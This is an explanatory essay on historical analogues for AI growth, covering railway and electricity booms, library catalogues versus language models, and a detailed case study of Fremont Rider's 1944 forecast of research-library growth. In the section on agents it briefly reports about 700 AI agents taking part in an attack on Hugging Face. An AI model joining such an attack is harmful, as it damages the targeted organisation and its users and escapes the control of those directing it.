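# Historical Analogues for the Growth of AI: Libraries, Universities, Transport Networks and How Far They Can Be Trusted

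## What grows in AI, and why people look to older institutions

A historical analogue for artificial intelligence (AI) is an earlier institution or technology whose history people use to understand or predict how AI develops. Economists mostly use railways and electricity. Libraries and universities are also candidates because, like AI, they gather knowledge and pass it on. The AI in question is mainly the large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and then writes new text. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT.

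Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies are very common. Barry Eichengreen, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026 of "a veritable analogy-fest". He described two rival comparisons. One likens today's investment to the railway boom of the 1870s, which ended badly in the 1880s. The other likens it to the electrification boom of the 1890s, which went smoothly but took three decades. Eichengreen preferred a third precedent, the 1987 share offering of Nippon Telegraph and Telephone, Japan's dominant telephone company. Its shares doubled in two months, peaked that April and were 25% lower a year later, although the business did well. The three precedents ended differently, and Eichengreen conceded that no analogy is perfect.

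Many others have compared AI to older technologies. In January 2020, a Google search for the exact phrase "AI is the new electricity" already returned about 37,000 hits, according to *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on electricity and military strength. A writer in City Journal considered the internet bubble, the space race, the railways, early radio and the electricity grid, rejected them all as poor matches, and proposed the chemical industry of the late nineteenth century instead. La Nación's *¿Contra qué podemos comparar el boom de la IA?* describes economists looking further and further back for comparisons, past the internet and electricity to the Industrial Revolution.

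People look to older institutions because AI's own record is short. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and a few years of data can't show effects over thirty years. The railways have a long record that includes booms, crashes and their after-effects. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Krugman (2026) counted himself among those who look to history for guidance, but admitted that this is "somewhat odd", since a transformative technology is by definition new.

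### Training and deployment

Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Deployment includes both running the trained model for users and people's use of it in work and daily life. Both training and deployment can grow (the usual word is scaling), but different things grow in each.

The computation, data and money used to train AI have all grown. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, partly because chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. The evidence on data is weaker. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, relays an Epoch estimate that training datasets had grown by 250% a year over fifteen years.

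Deployment can be measured by users, the tasks they give the model, and the firms that build it into their work. These are harder to count, so analysts often measure capacity instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long chain of steps by itself, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. The estimate covers what the chips could serve, not how much of that capacity people used or what they used it for.

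Which part of an old institution is comparable depends on whether we are measuring the building of AI or its use. Laying track is a little like building data centres and training models, and carrying passengers is a little like serving users. Comparing the growth of training computation with the growth of railway passengers means very little, because it compares building with use. Spending on chips falls under both, because the same kinds of chip are used for training models and serving users.

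### Quality, speed and reach

Growth in an institution can also mean three separate things: the quality of its service, the speed at which it grows, and its reach, which is the share of people or places it serves.

| | Quality | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | How often a reader finds the right book | Volumes added in a year | Share of residents who borrow |
| University | What graduates know and can do | Yearly growth in student numbers | Share of each age group that enrols |
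| Railway | Journey time between two cities | Miles of track added in a year | Share of towns with a station |
| AI | Scores on tests of ability | Yearly growth in training computation | Share of adults or firms that use it |

In the railway row, two kinds of speed are easy to confuse. How fast the trains run is a measure of quality, while "speed" here means how fast the network grows. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* reports that the journey from the American east coast to California took three months by wagon or 40 days by sea, and that the transcontinental railway cut it to under four days. That is an improvement in quality, and it doesn't measure how many towns had a station.

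The three can also follow quite different curves within one system. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many ability tests into a single score, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rises by a steady amount while the computation behind it multiplies. An analyst can therefore make AI's growth look explosive by plotting computation, or orderly by plotting the score.

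### The vocabulary of growth and forecasting

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current rate. If the yearly factor is *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. For training computation, with *g* = 5, this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months.

The value of *g* in the formula can change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and by a factor of about 2.5 a year after that, so the doubling time rose from under five months to nine. Growth has slowed but is still exponential.

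A logistic curve starts almost like an exponential one, then levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the time when the curve is halfway up. If 1% of households own a device and ownership at first doubles every year, pure doubling gives 8% after three years, 64% after six and an impossible 128% after seven. A logistic curve with the same start and a ceiling of 100% gives 7.5% after three years, 39% after six, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. The two differ by only half a percentage point after three years, well within the error of most surveys. Because early data fit both curves, a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from something else, often a historical analogue.

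A slowdown does not prove that growth has reached its limit either. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. They took this to mean that the curious early users had run out. They may be right, but the chip figures show that growth can continue after a first rush ends.

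Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or places. Measuring it requires knowing how much people use the technology, as well as how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) credits the standard definition to the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who in 1995 gave such technologies three properties. In the plain wording of *AI and the Economy* (2026), these are broad use across industries, continuous improvement, and strong complementarities with other innovations, meaning that each makes the others more productive. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New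 Industrial Revolution?*, explains the idea by contrast: a better bread oven makes bakers more productive, while steam power raised productivity throughout the economy. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the letters in ChatGPT.)

Sources list different numbers of such technologies. Kishtainy uses steam, electricity, and information and communications technology as his three precedents. *AI and the Economy* gives five examples, including the internal combustion engine, and lists the internet separately from computers. The difference matters for forecasting.

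A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters judge similar enough to the present one, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, as AI needs data centres, and three in four ended in a bust. The reference class here is the 200 booms, and the base rate of busts is 75%. If Kishtainy's three technologies were the class, the base rate of any outcome could only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. A larger class gives a more precise number, but it includes cases less similar to AI, such as British bicycle makers of the 1890s.

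### Three uses of an analogue

People use analogues to illustrate, to suggest causes, and to predict.

An illustration helps someone picture an unfamiliar thing. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors members of the public choose for AI, includes one person who compared it to a librarian who helps you find the right book, and another who called it "a magical library". Neither person was making a forecast, so it would be unreasonable to object that AI differs from a librarian in other ways.

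An analogue can also suggest causes. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) recounts that American factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the floor around small electric motors, decades after the technology arrived. A researcher might then ask whether offices, too, must reorganise before they gain from AI. According to the psychologist Dedre Gentner, people draw such inferences by matching the parts of the known case to the parts of the new one, then applying whatever else they know about the first case to the second. The resulting inference is not guaranteed to be correct, as Gentner explains in *Analogy* (2025). It must fit the rest of the comparison and not contradict what people already know about the new case, and it should be relevant to their goal if they have one.

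This second use does not require close similarity. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that much of the comparison is still useful, despite critics' objection that the two technologies are very different. For example, after the Second World War the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. People drafting an AI treaty can learn from that even if they don't believe AI resembles nuclear weapons. Hatz also considers it useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

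Prediction is the most demanding use of an analogue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes the heuristic role of analogies, suggesting lines of inquiry, from their justificatory role, giving grounds for believing a conclusion. A prediction from history depends on the second role, and prediction is the only one of the three uses we can score. Suppose a forecaster uses the base rate above to give a 75% chance that the AI boom ends in a bust by a stated date, with "bust" defined in advance. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If the bust comes, the score is (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06; if not, it is 0.75², or about 0.56. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 either way. It takes scores from many forecasts to show whether the method is any good.

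These uses overlap. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that people in an uncertain moment reach for a story with a reassuring ending and leave that ending unspoken. For example, a speaker who compares AI with the nuclear arms race evokes a race that the powers survived. On this account, an illustration can imply a prediction, and nobody has to answer for it because it has no date or probability. Tooze may be too hard on analogies in general, since Eichengreen's precedents are not reassuring, but the mechanism he describes is real enough to watch for.

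### Two positions on the precedents

The main disagreement is whether AI belongs with the earlier general-purpose technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to arrive gradually, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They do not mean that the effects will be small. Kishtainy largely agrees, but adds that computers brought benefits sooner than steam had, and that AI may well be faster than its predecessors.

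On the other side, the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, after which the pace of older technologies would be a poor guide. It also thinks that AI already spreads in an unusual way. A hospital had to buy and install older prediction software, but a doctor can open a chatbot on their own, so the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than on cautious institutions. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues against the first camp that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, though it does not show that AI is discontinuous with them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does come to improve itself.

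The two camps disagree even about the present. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The questions differed, and very likely the samples did too. Set beside the spread of the telephone or the personal computer, the first figure would make AI look slow and the second would make it look astonishingly fast. Much of the damage in historical comparison happens at this stage, before any history comes into it, and a fixed order of work helps to prevent it:

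1. Name the property that the two cases share, and decide whether it belongs to training or to deployment.
2. Read the historical record, including what people counted and how.
3. Test the growth rate, the quality, the reach, the spending and the delay separately.
4. Combine several cases, some of them with unwelcome endings.
5. Look for the points where AI differs, and work out which way each one pushes the result.
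6. If the result is a prediction, write down the quantity, the date and the probability.

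## Naming the property that carries the comparison: library catalogues and language models

Someone who says "AI is the new library" may mean that chatbots help people find things out, that they hold a lot of text, that almost anybody can use them, or that they will spread the way public libraries did. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the other three, so historical evidence can't count for or against the comparison until the speaker says which one they mean.

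Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), all researchers at Google, call loose comparisons of this sort "gestalt analogies" in *AI is (not) the new*. They accept that such comparisons convey how big a change might be, but object that nobody can tell which property carries the comparison. Is the printing press a precedent because it spread texts widely, because it upset the people who had controlled knowledge, or because culture changed quickly afterwards? They worry that a government that settles on the wrong property will apply an old remedy to a problem AI doesn't have. Forecasters have the same trouble choosing what to measure. They should measure the cost of an answer if printing matters because it made copies cheap, or whom people believe if it matters because it weakened old authorities, and the second could change far more slowly.

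### Site, principle and mechanism

Qadri and colleagues divide a technology's effect into three parts. The site is the activity people use the technology for, such as finding information. The governing logic is the principle that determines how the technology treats knowledge at that site. The mechanism is the physical or computational means of applying that principle.

The site matters because the same technology can have different effects in different places. The telegraph let newspapers report events sooner. In commodity markets, it reorganised trading and helped create modern financial speculation. The comparison "AI is the new telegraph" could therefore hold for newspapers but not for markets.

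Separating a tool's principle from its mechanism shows how fundamental a change is. The index at the back of a book, the card catalogue and PageRank (Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them) all work on the principle of pointing to a source. A card catalogue has almost nothing physically in common with PageRank, yet readers use both in much the same way. A language model changes the principle as well as the mechanism, because it does not work by pointing to a source.

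| | Site | Organising principle | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card catalogue | Finding information | Point to the source | Cards in drawers |
| Search engine | Finding information | Point to the source | Ranking of web pages by their links |
| Encyclopaedia | Summarising a field | Rely on the judgement of named people | Entries that contributors write and sign |
| Language model | Both | Infer a likely answer from patterns in text | Prediction of the next word or piece of a word |

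Qadri and colleagues then divide a technology's consequences into structural and contingent. Structural consequences follow from the mechanism, and the technology can't operate without making them possible. Contingent consequences depend on choices and institutions. They class the end of scribes' copying errors as structural, because the printing press could produce thousands of identical copies. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers.

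This distinction is probably the most useful part of the framework for learning from history. A structural consequence should recur wherever its mechanism does, while a contingent one also requires similar institutions. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to split a modern church has to identify who would play the role that the princes played.

### From the catalogue card to the generated answer

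Suppose a reader wants to know why a local canal company failed. She looks up the canal in the library catalogue and finds a card with an author, a title, a date and a shelf mark. She fetches the book and reads the author's explanation. If it is wrong, she knows who made the mistake and can look for somebody who disagrees.

If she asks a language model instead, she gets a paragraph with no shelf mark. The reason lies in the training. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. The model gives a text of *n* tokens the probability

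P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Training searches for the settings that make the training text as probable as possible. The reader's question then fills the first places in the sequence, and the model draws the remaining tokens one at a time.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains how this affects sources in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a post on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth. Many questions never appeared in the training text, so the model can answer them only by treating different-looking passages as similar and pooling what followed them. But pooling also discards who wrote each passage, so the paragraph on the canal might draw on a company history, a student essay and forty books about other canals.

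Qadri and colleagues conclude that the loss of provenance, the record of where a claim came from, is structural. They also expect readers to stop finding neighbouring books by chance, and to receive finished answers instead of choosing between sources and weighing them. They expect claims to lose their context, because a model can present a finding from a peer-reviewed paper and a remark from a chat forum in identical prose.

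The argument about lost provenance is much stronger than the others. Finding a neighbouring book by chance depends on open shelves at least as much as on the catalogue, so a library with closed stacks also loses most of these discoveries. A model will also suggest neighbouring books if asked. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that critics also accused search engines of making readers passive, and they offer no measurements of what readers do under either system.

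### What citations bring back

Many chatbots now search before they answer. The program finds relevant passages in a collection or on the web and adds them to the question, and the model writes its answer from both, often with links to the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The links give our reader an address again, so she can open the company history and check the answer.

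Qadri and colleagues grant that this makes the loss partial instead of total, but they deny that it restores the catalogue, because the model still rewrites the passages and the reader sees the rewritten version first. They find citation tools added to generated text equally inadequate, since the model has already blended the sources that a citation would need to point to.

This seems too strong for single claims. A working link to a passage that supports the sentence gives the reader most of what a catalogue card did. She still can't see which passages the search left out, or whether the model softened what it found. But Qadri and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a strict form of retrieval in which the model may write only from the passages it has found, which suggests that retrieval restores more than a little.

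The political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add a further qualification in *AI as Social Technology*. They write that a person with the right access to the model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources using influence functions, which estimate how much the output would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. But this method gives only a set of partial contributions, and ordinary readers don't have the access it requires. Qadri and colleagues themselves allow that their line is open to dispute, because a model's opacity may be structural or may come from companies' choices not to publish training data or pay for auditing. Their original claim holds only in a narrower form, which is that an ordinary reader can't trace a model's unaided answer to its sources.

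When people use a language model to summarise a field, the encyclopaedia is a closer comparison than the catalogue. Readers could see and contest what Diderot put into his *Encyclopédie*, and critics could answer the author of a signed entry. A model's summary leans towards whatever is common in its training text, as adjusted by later training on people's ratings. Qadri and colleagues call this consensus only in the statistical sense of a central tendency, because nobody reached it by argument. A model can describe both sides of a dispute, but the reader cannot tell from the answer whether two people or a third of the field held the minority view.

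### Models as a way of passing on what people know

Library catalogues and language models work on different principles, but Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans place them in the same family in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that people should stop thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents and see them as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated.

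People pass every technology on to one another, but Shalizi reserves the word "cultural" for technologies that change how things are passed on. Gopnik's list, which Willison (2025) quotes, includes writing, print, pictures, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia. Steam and electricity do not qualify, because they had large effects on culture but were not ways of transmitting it. If the four authors are right, the precedents that economists like best are the wrong kind, at least for questions about knowledge. This does not really conflict with Qadri and colleagues, since one group is describing what people use the technology for and the other how it works.

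Farrell and colleagues use "social" technologies to mean markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which coordinate large numbers of people through summaries. For example, a baker can respond to a rise in the price of flour without knowing which harvest failed. Such summaries are lossy, meaning they leave out details that nobody can recover from them. A language model is a lossy summary of its training text. Unlike a catalogue, it can also rearrange what it summarises, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. On this view, a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

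If this account is right, models should be most reliable in situations that were common in the training text and least reliable in rare or new ones, because training rewards accuracy on average. Researchers can test this. The account also suggests looking for remedies like those that print and markets acquired. Print gained editors, peer review and libel law, and markets gained deposit insurance and securities regulators, all through sustained effort by people inside and outside each trade.

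Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, thinks enthusiasts who hear a put-down when AI is compared to writing underrate writing. Writing let people step back from language and build things that speech could not support, such as the index and the scientific paper.

In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi took the social half of the argument further. They propose comparing AI with older systems by what each leaves out and who gains from the omission. Their best example is the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers needn't inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and kept the difference. Farmers knew they were losing money but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble when governments use language models to summarise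 public comments, because the models pick out broad themes well but tend to miss the rare, unexpected comment, which may be the useful one.

They say they are not trying to predict the future, and make only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies equipped with AI will prove less controllable than either supporters hope or critics fear. Their precedents suggest causes to look for, but nobody can derive a growth rate or a date from them.

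### The objection from agents

A card catalogue does nothing until somebody opens a drawer, but AI systems increasingly act without such close direction. The sociologist Carrigan (2026) reported in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, after two weeks with the newer tools, that agents can "autonomously conceive and deploy projects with minimal instructions". Rao cites a count by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of roughly 700 agents that took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026), which Evans co-wrote, calls the collective behaviour of such agents an essential area of study.

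The Science article conceded that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, but held that language models were not and that more data and computing power would not make them so. Five months later, in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell granted that the models had improved but kept to his position. Shalizi argues, more bluntly, that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent, and that worrying about its intentions makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called the idea of models as budding agents a "category error", noting that people have long talked about markets and nations as though these had minds.

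*Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (Newport, 2026) offers some support. It describes an ordinary "agent swarm" as a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into steps and sends each step to the model separately. In September 2026, however, Newport added a note that this description could give the wrong impression of the Hugging Face attack.

The reply deals with whether a model has beliefs and goals, but a historical comparison depends more on what the whole system does. Once a program turns a model's text into commands that alter files or contact other computers, the results can harm someone whether or not anything intended them. Shalizi's description of training is also incomplete for such systems because, as he notes, training on human ratings optimizes for something other than reproducing the original text.

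Bureaucracy gives Farrell and Shalizi a better precedent than the library catalogue. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as inhuman systems with a "drive" to expand but nothing like a human purpose. A bureaucracy can evict a tenant without anyone wishing him harm. The library comparison works reasonably well for a model that answers questions, but bureaucracy is a closer match for one that carries out tasks.

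### Precedents for size and precedents for speed

A precedent can be a good guide to how much a technology changes but useless for predicting how long the change takes. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (Hua, 2026), a company preprint, turns this into a rule while arguing that AI will end the keyboard's dominance in office work. It sorts earlier changes in how people produce text into three groups.

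The shifts from speech to writing and from manuscript to print can help us judge how large a change AI might bring. A press produced about 3,600 pages a day, compared with 40 for a skilled copyist, and this changed the economics of knowledge. But writing took millennia to spread, and printing took more than a century because people had to build presses, paper supplies and a publishing trade. AI reaches users through phones and networks they already have, so Hua rejects both cases as guides to how fast it will spread.

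Hua prefers the office keyboard as a precedent for the pace of change in organisations. About 25% of American workers used one in 1984 and roughly 50% in 1993. The precedent for how quickly individuals adopt a device is the touchscreen phone. Smartphones reached 35% of American adults within four years of the iPhone's launch in 2007. This comparison is also limited, because people adopted the new device quickly but kept typing, on glass instead of keys.

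The rule is sensible, although Hua doesn't test whether comparisons with keyboards or phones predict anything. Hua also breaks the rule in a later passage, which lines up writing, printing, the typewriter, the computer, the smartphone and generative AI to show that transitions are speeding up, from millennia to two months. The series includes the two cases that Hua had ruled out for comparing speed. The measure also changes, from the reorganisation of European learning to the number of people who had tried a chatbot. And AI relies on existing phones only on the user's side, because the data centres still have to be built.

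Farrell adds a political reason for the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect: people fight over how to reorganise society around a new technology and who benefits. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, much of the speed of this change is contingent. A forecaster who bases a date for AI on the history of printing therefore also assumes early modern Europe's institutions.

### "AI is the new library" as three claims

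The slogan can now become three claims that might turn out to be false.

A claim about quality could be that people who use a language model with citations find a correct answer, and a source that supports it, at least as often as people who use a library catalogue and its books. This claim concerns deployment. A fair test would randomly assign people to one method, give everyone the same time and questions, half of them on obscure subjects, and mark answers and sources separately. Qadri and colleagues give reason to expect that the model's users will do worse on sources, and Farrell and colleagues give reason to expect that they will do worse on obscure subjects. They might still do much better on common questions, and an overall verdict of "better" would hide these differences.

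A claim about reach could be that in a given country and month, more adults look something up with a language model than use a public library, and that this also holds among adults who live far from a library. This claim is again about deployment. To test it, researchers should ask the same people about both in one survey, and count people rather than questions. Even if the claim held, it would not show that schools or courts had made models their standard way of finding information, which Hua treats as a separate and slower process.

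A claim about speed could be that the amount of text used to train leading models will keep doubling at a steady interval until 2035, as the holdings of American research libraries once seemed to do. This claim compares text with text. It is false if the doubling time lengthens from one five-year period to the next, even if the total is still growing fast.

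## Extending a growth rate: research libraries and the forecast of 1944

In *The Scholar and the Future of the Research Library* (1944), Fremont Rider, who ran the library of Wesleyan University in Connecticut, reported that American research libraries had doubled in size about every sixteen years for more than a century, and worked out what would happen if that growth continued. Other librarians tested his forecast repeatedly over the next fifty years, so we can see where it went wrong and how early anyone could have known.

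### Two hundred million books at Yale

Rider's example was Yale, whose library held 2,748,000 volumes in 1938. Something that doubles every T years multiplies by 2^(t/T) in t years, so a century at Rider's rate gives

2,748,000 × 2^(100/16) = 2,748,000 × 76.1 ≈ 209 million volumes.

Rider published a round 200 million, for the year 2040, and everything else at Yale grew in proportion. Time magazine reported that in 1938 the books filled 80 miles of shelves and the catalogue 10,000 drawers. Multiplying by 76 gives about 6,100 miles and 760,000 drawers, which is close to what Rider printed. Keyes Metcalf, in *The Promise of Microprint* (1945), listed the other consequences: eight acres of floor for the catalogue, twelve million new books a year, and more than 6,000 people to catalogue them. (The twelve million looks high. Doubling every sixteen years means growth of 4.4% a year, and 4.4% of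 200 million is about nine million.)

Rider wanted libraries to adopt the microcard, a catalogue card with the text of the catalogued book printed in miniature on the back. In *The Future of the Research Library*, an article that previewed his own book, he divided the cost of growth into buying, cataloguing, binding and storing. He argued that growth would soon cancel out any ordinary saving, and that only a method that cut all four costs at once would help.

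He said in the book that he did not think sixteen-year doubling could go on for ever, but he called a slowdown only "remotely probable" in the foreseeable future. In 1945 he told his critics that the exact rate hardly mattered, because the numbers would still be "astronomical" even if libraries took twenty, thirty or forty years to double.

If Yale's collection had doubled every twenty years, it would have reached 88 million volumes after a century. Doubling every thirty years would have given 28 million, and every forty years 15.5 million. The smallest of these collections would need about 450 miles of shelving instead of 6,000, which is still a lot, but a university could plan for it without changing the form of the book. The case for something as drastic as the microcard therefore depended on the growth rate.

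### What a sceptic could see in 1945

Metcalf directed the libraries at Harvard and admired Rider's book, but he thought growth had already begun to slow before the Depression. A library that doubles every sixteen years quadruples in thirty-two, and none of the New York Public Library, Harvard and Yale had quadrupled in the previous thirty-two years. He added that libraries of any type tend to grow more slowly as they get larger. He also suggested looking at the great libraries of England and France, which were old enough to show what happens to libraries later on.

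Harvard's figures support him. Its library held about 3.34 million volumes in 1932 and 3.94 million in 1938, a doubling time of about 25 years. Rider had measured growth from 1831 to 1938 as a single period, and an average over 107 years can hide a slowdown in the last ten or twenty.

Metcalf also applied the method to Rider's own remedy. He calculated that if microcards led librarians to list every article and chapter separately, Yale's catalogue might cover half a square mile by 2040. Rider answered that on the same assumptions the printed books would cover another twelve square miles. Neither man believed the assumptions, and the exchange mostly shows that any proposal can be made to look absurd by extrapolating far enough.

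### Thirty years of tests

Axford made the first check on the post-war record in *Rider Revisited* (1962). He compared the 1946 and 1960 sizes of the 25 American university libraries that held more than a million volumes in 1960. They had grown by 78% on average, and he counted only four that had doubled. He concluded that Rider's rule weakened as libraries grew.

Axford's data were poor. His text names Berkeley among the four, but his table gives Berkeley 81% and Michigan 122%. The table also gives one Iowa library 58% growth when the volumes printed beside it imply 172%. Piternick (1963), in *Library Growth and Academic Quality*, found that some of the 1946 figures came from a directory that could be several years out of date, that the average gave a small library's percentage the same weight as Harvard's, and that Axford had treated a fourteen-year period as fifteen. The missing year matters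 because doubling every sixteen years produces growth of only 83% in fourteen, so Axford's 78% was close to the rate he thought he had refuted.

With better figures, Piternick calculated a doubling time of 20.1 years for the same libraries. Over the previous 14 years it had been 20.7 years, so their growth had not slowed. He then returned to the 20 university libraries that Rider had used. The ten older ones had doubled every 16 years up to 1938 and every 25 years afterwards. Over the same periods, the doubling time of the ten newer ones had risen from about 11 years to 22.

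Rider's list showed a clear slowdown and Axford's showed none, most likely because Axford had picked his libraries by their size at the end of the period. A library that had stalled at 400,000 volumes, as Georgetown's had, was too small to qualify, while UCLA's, which had nearly tripled, was large enough. Rider's list included stalled libraries because he had chosen them before anyone knew how much they would grow.

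In 1965 a team at Purdue University took statistics from 58 research libraries for the years 1951 to 1964 and projected them to 1980. The average library was doubling every 17 years and the fourteen largest every 18 to 20. Reviewers took this as a vindication of Rider. The team saw little reason to expect a slowdown before 1980, but the 1973 edition of the study described library growth as faltering. The 1951 to 1964 data came from some of the richest years American universities ever had, so they could not show how libraries would grow once money ran short.

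In *The Growth Rates of Major Academic Libraries* (1976), Leach chose a period that included the shortage. The 25 largest research libraries grew by an average of 4.8% a year between 1963 and 1974, which seems to confirm Rider again, but their individual rates varied widely, and the largest libraries mostly grew the slowest. Texas and Toronto were doubling every ten years, while Harvard was doubling every 32.

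Leach put the turning point at about three million volumes. Five of the seven libraries he could follow past that size grew more slowly afterwards, as did four of five at 3.5 million and all three at four million. This is weak evidence for a threshold, because each library's years above it came after its years below it. Federal money for libraries dried up over that decade, so libraries of every size had reason to slow down. The general link between size and slower growth is better supported, because it also appears in comparisons of different libraries over the same years.

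Leach also compared Rider's projections with the actual holdings of eleven of the libraries. By 1954, one doubling period after the starting date, ten of the eleven were already behind their projections. By 1970 the group as a whole was 34% below projection, although Illinois was slightly ahead and North Carolina was 20% ahead.

The latest count for Yale, from the late 1990s, is 10 million volumes. It comes from Henderson (1998), *Re: Science 4 September on Copyright*, a message to an electronic mailing list. The other counts below come from Leach.

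| Year | Yale's volumes | Rider's rate from 1938 | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | |
| 1954 | 4.2 million | 5.5 million | 25 years |
| 1970 | 5.6 million | 11.0 million | 39 years |
| 1997 | 10 million | 35.4 million | 33 years |

Over the whole period, Yale's library doubled about every 32 years, half Rider's rate. The forecast was already three and a half times too high with four decades left.

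Metcalf was also partly wrong. He had expected large libraries to grow arithmetically, adding about the same number of books each year. Henderson's figures for Rider's ten older libraries show an average of 1.2 million volumes in 1938, 2.7 million in 1968, 4.1 million in 1983 and 5.7 million in 1997. Yearly additions rose from about 50,000 to more than 110,000, and the doubling time stayed between 25 and 30 years, so growth was still roughly exponential, though at a much lower rate.

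### Why the rate did not hold

Some of the error was in the growth rate Rider started from. He had measured doubling times of 22 years for men's colleges, 16 for older universities and 9.5 for newer ones. The 16-year figure came from one group of ten, and Piternick thought 13 years would have been more typical of the twenty universities together. Harvard and Yale held more than half of the ten's books in 1938, so the group's growth was largely theirs. Young libraries also grow fast because they start with few books. Most of the ten had fewer than 10,000 volumes in 1831, so the gift of one large private collection could have doubled a library's holdings.

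The rest of the explanation is mostly money. Doubling a library of 10,000 volumes takes 10,000 books, and doubling one of three million takes three million, plus the staff to order and catalogue them. The growth rate therefore stays constant only if the budget keeps growing. Ontario increased funding in the 1960s to improve graduate teaching at Toronto, and the university's library more than doubled in eleven years. In the United States, federal funding rose in the 1960s and then fell, and high inflation soon followed. Werking's *Collection Growth and Expenditures in Academic Libraries* (1991) followed 69 research libraries and found that the median one grew by 52% between 1967 and 1977 and by 32% in the next decade. Those are doubling times of about 17 and 25 years, so anyone who looked only at the first decade would have thought Rider's law still held.

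Space mattered less than Rider's miles of shelving suggest. Metcalf pointed out that in 1941 a plain book stack for 1.1 million volumes cost $175,000, while one New England college kept half a million volumes in a building worth over a million dollars. The ten libraries whose annual reports Leach read were all building or planning to build. Some large libraries, including Yale and Chicago, also removed books they no longer wanted. Piternick thought this probably improved their collections while making their growth rates look worse.

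Rider underrated sharing. In his book he had considered both weeding and pooling collections, and found them inadequate because scholars want the text close at hand. Metcalf thought the country needed one copy of each research work somewhere, and a good way to find and borrow it. Libraries moved a long way towards his view. By Henderson's figures, borrowing between libraries rose 132% from 1986 to 1997.

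Henderson regarded this as a disaster. He calculated that between 1970 and 1995 world research grew 3.2 times and the collections of 41 research libraries only 1.6 times. He accused universities of underfunding their libraries and blaming the publishers, though he was not neutral, since he edited a journal about publishing. Even so, his figures show that the literature Rider worried about was still growing, although libraries had stopped trying to own a constant share of it.

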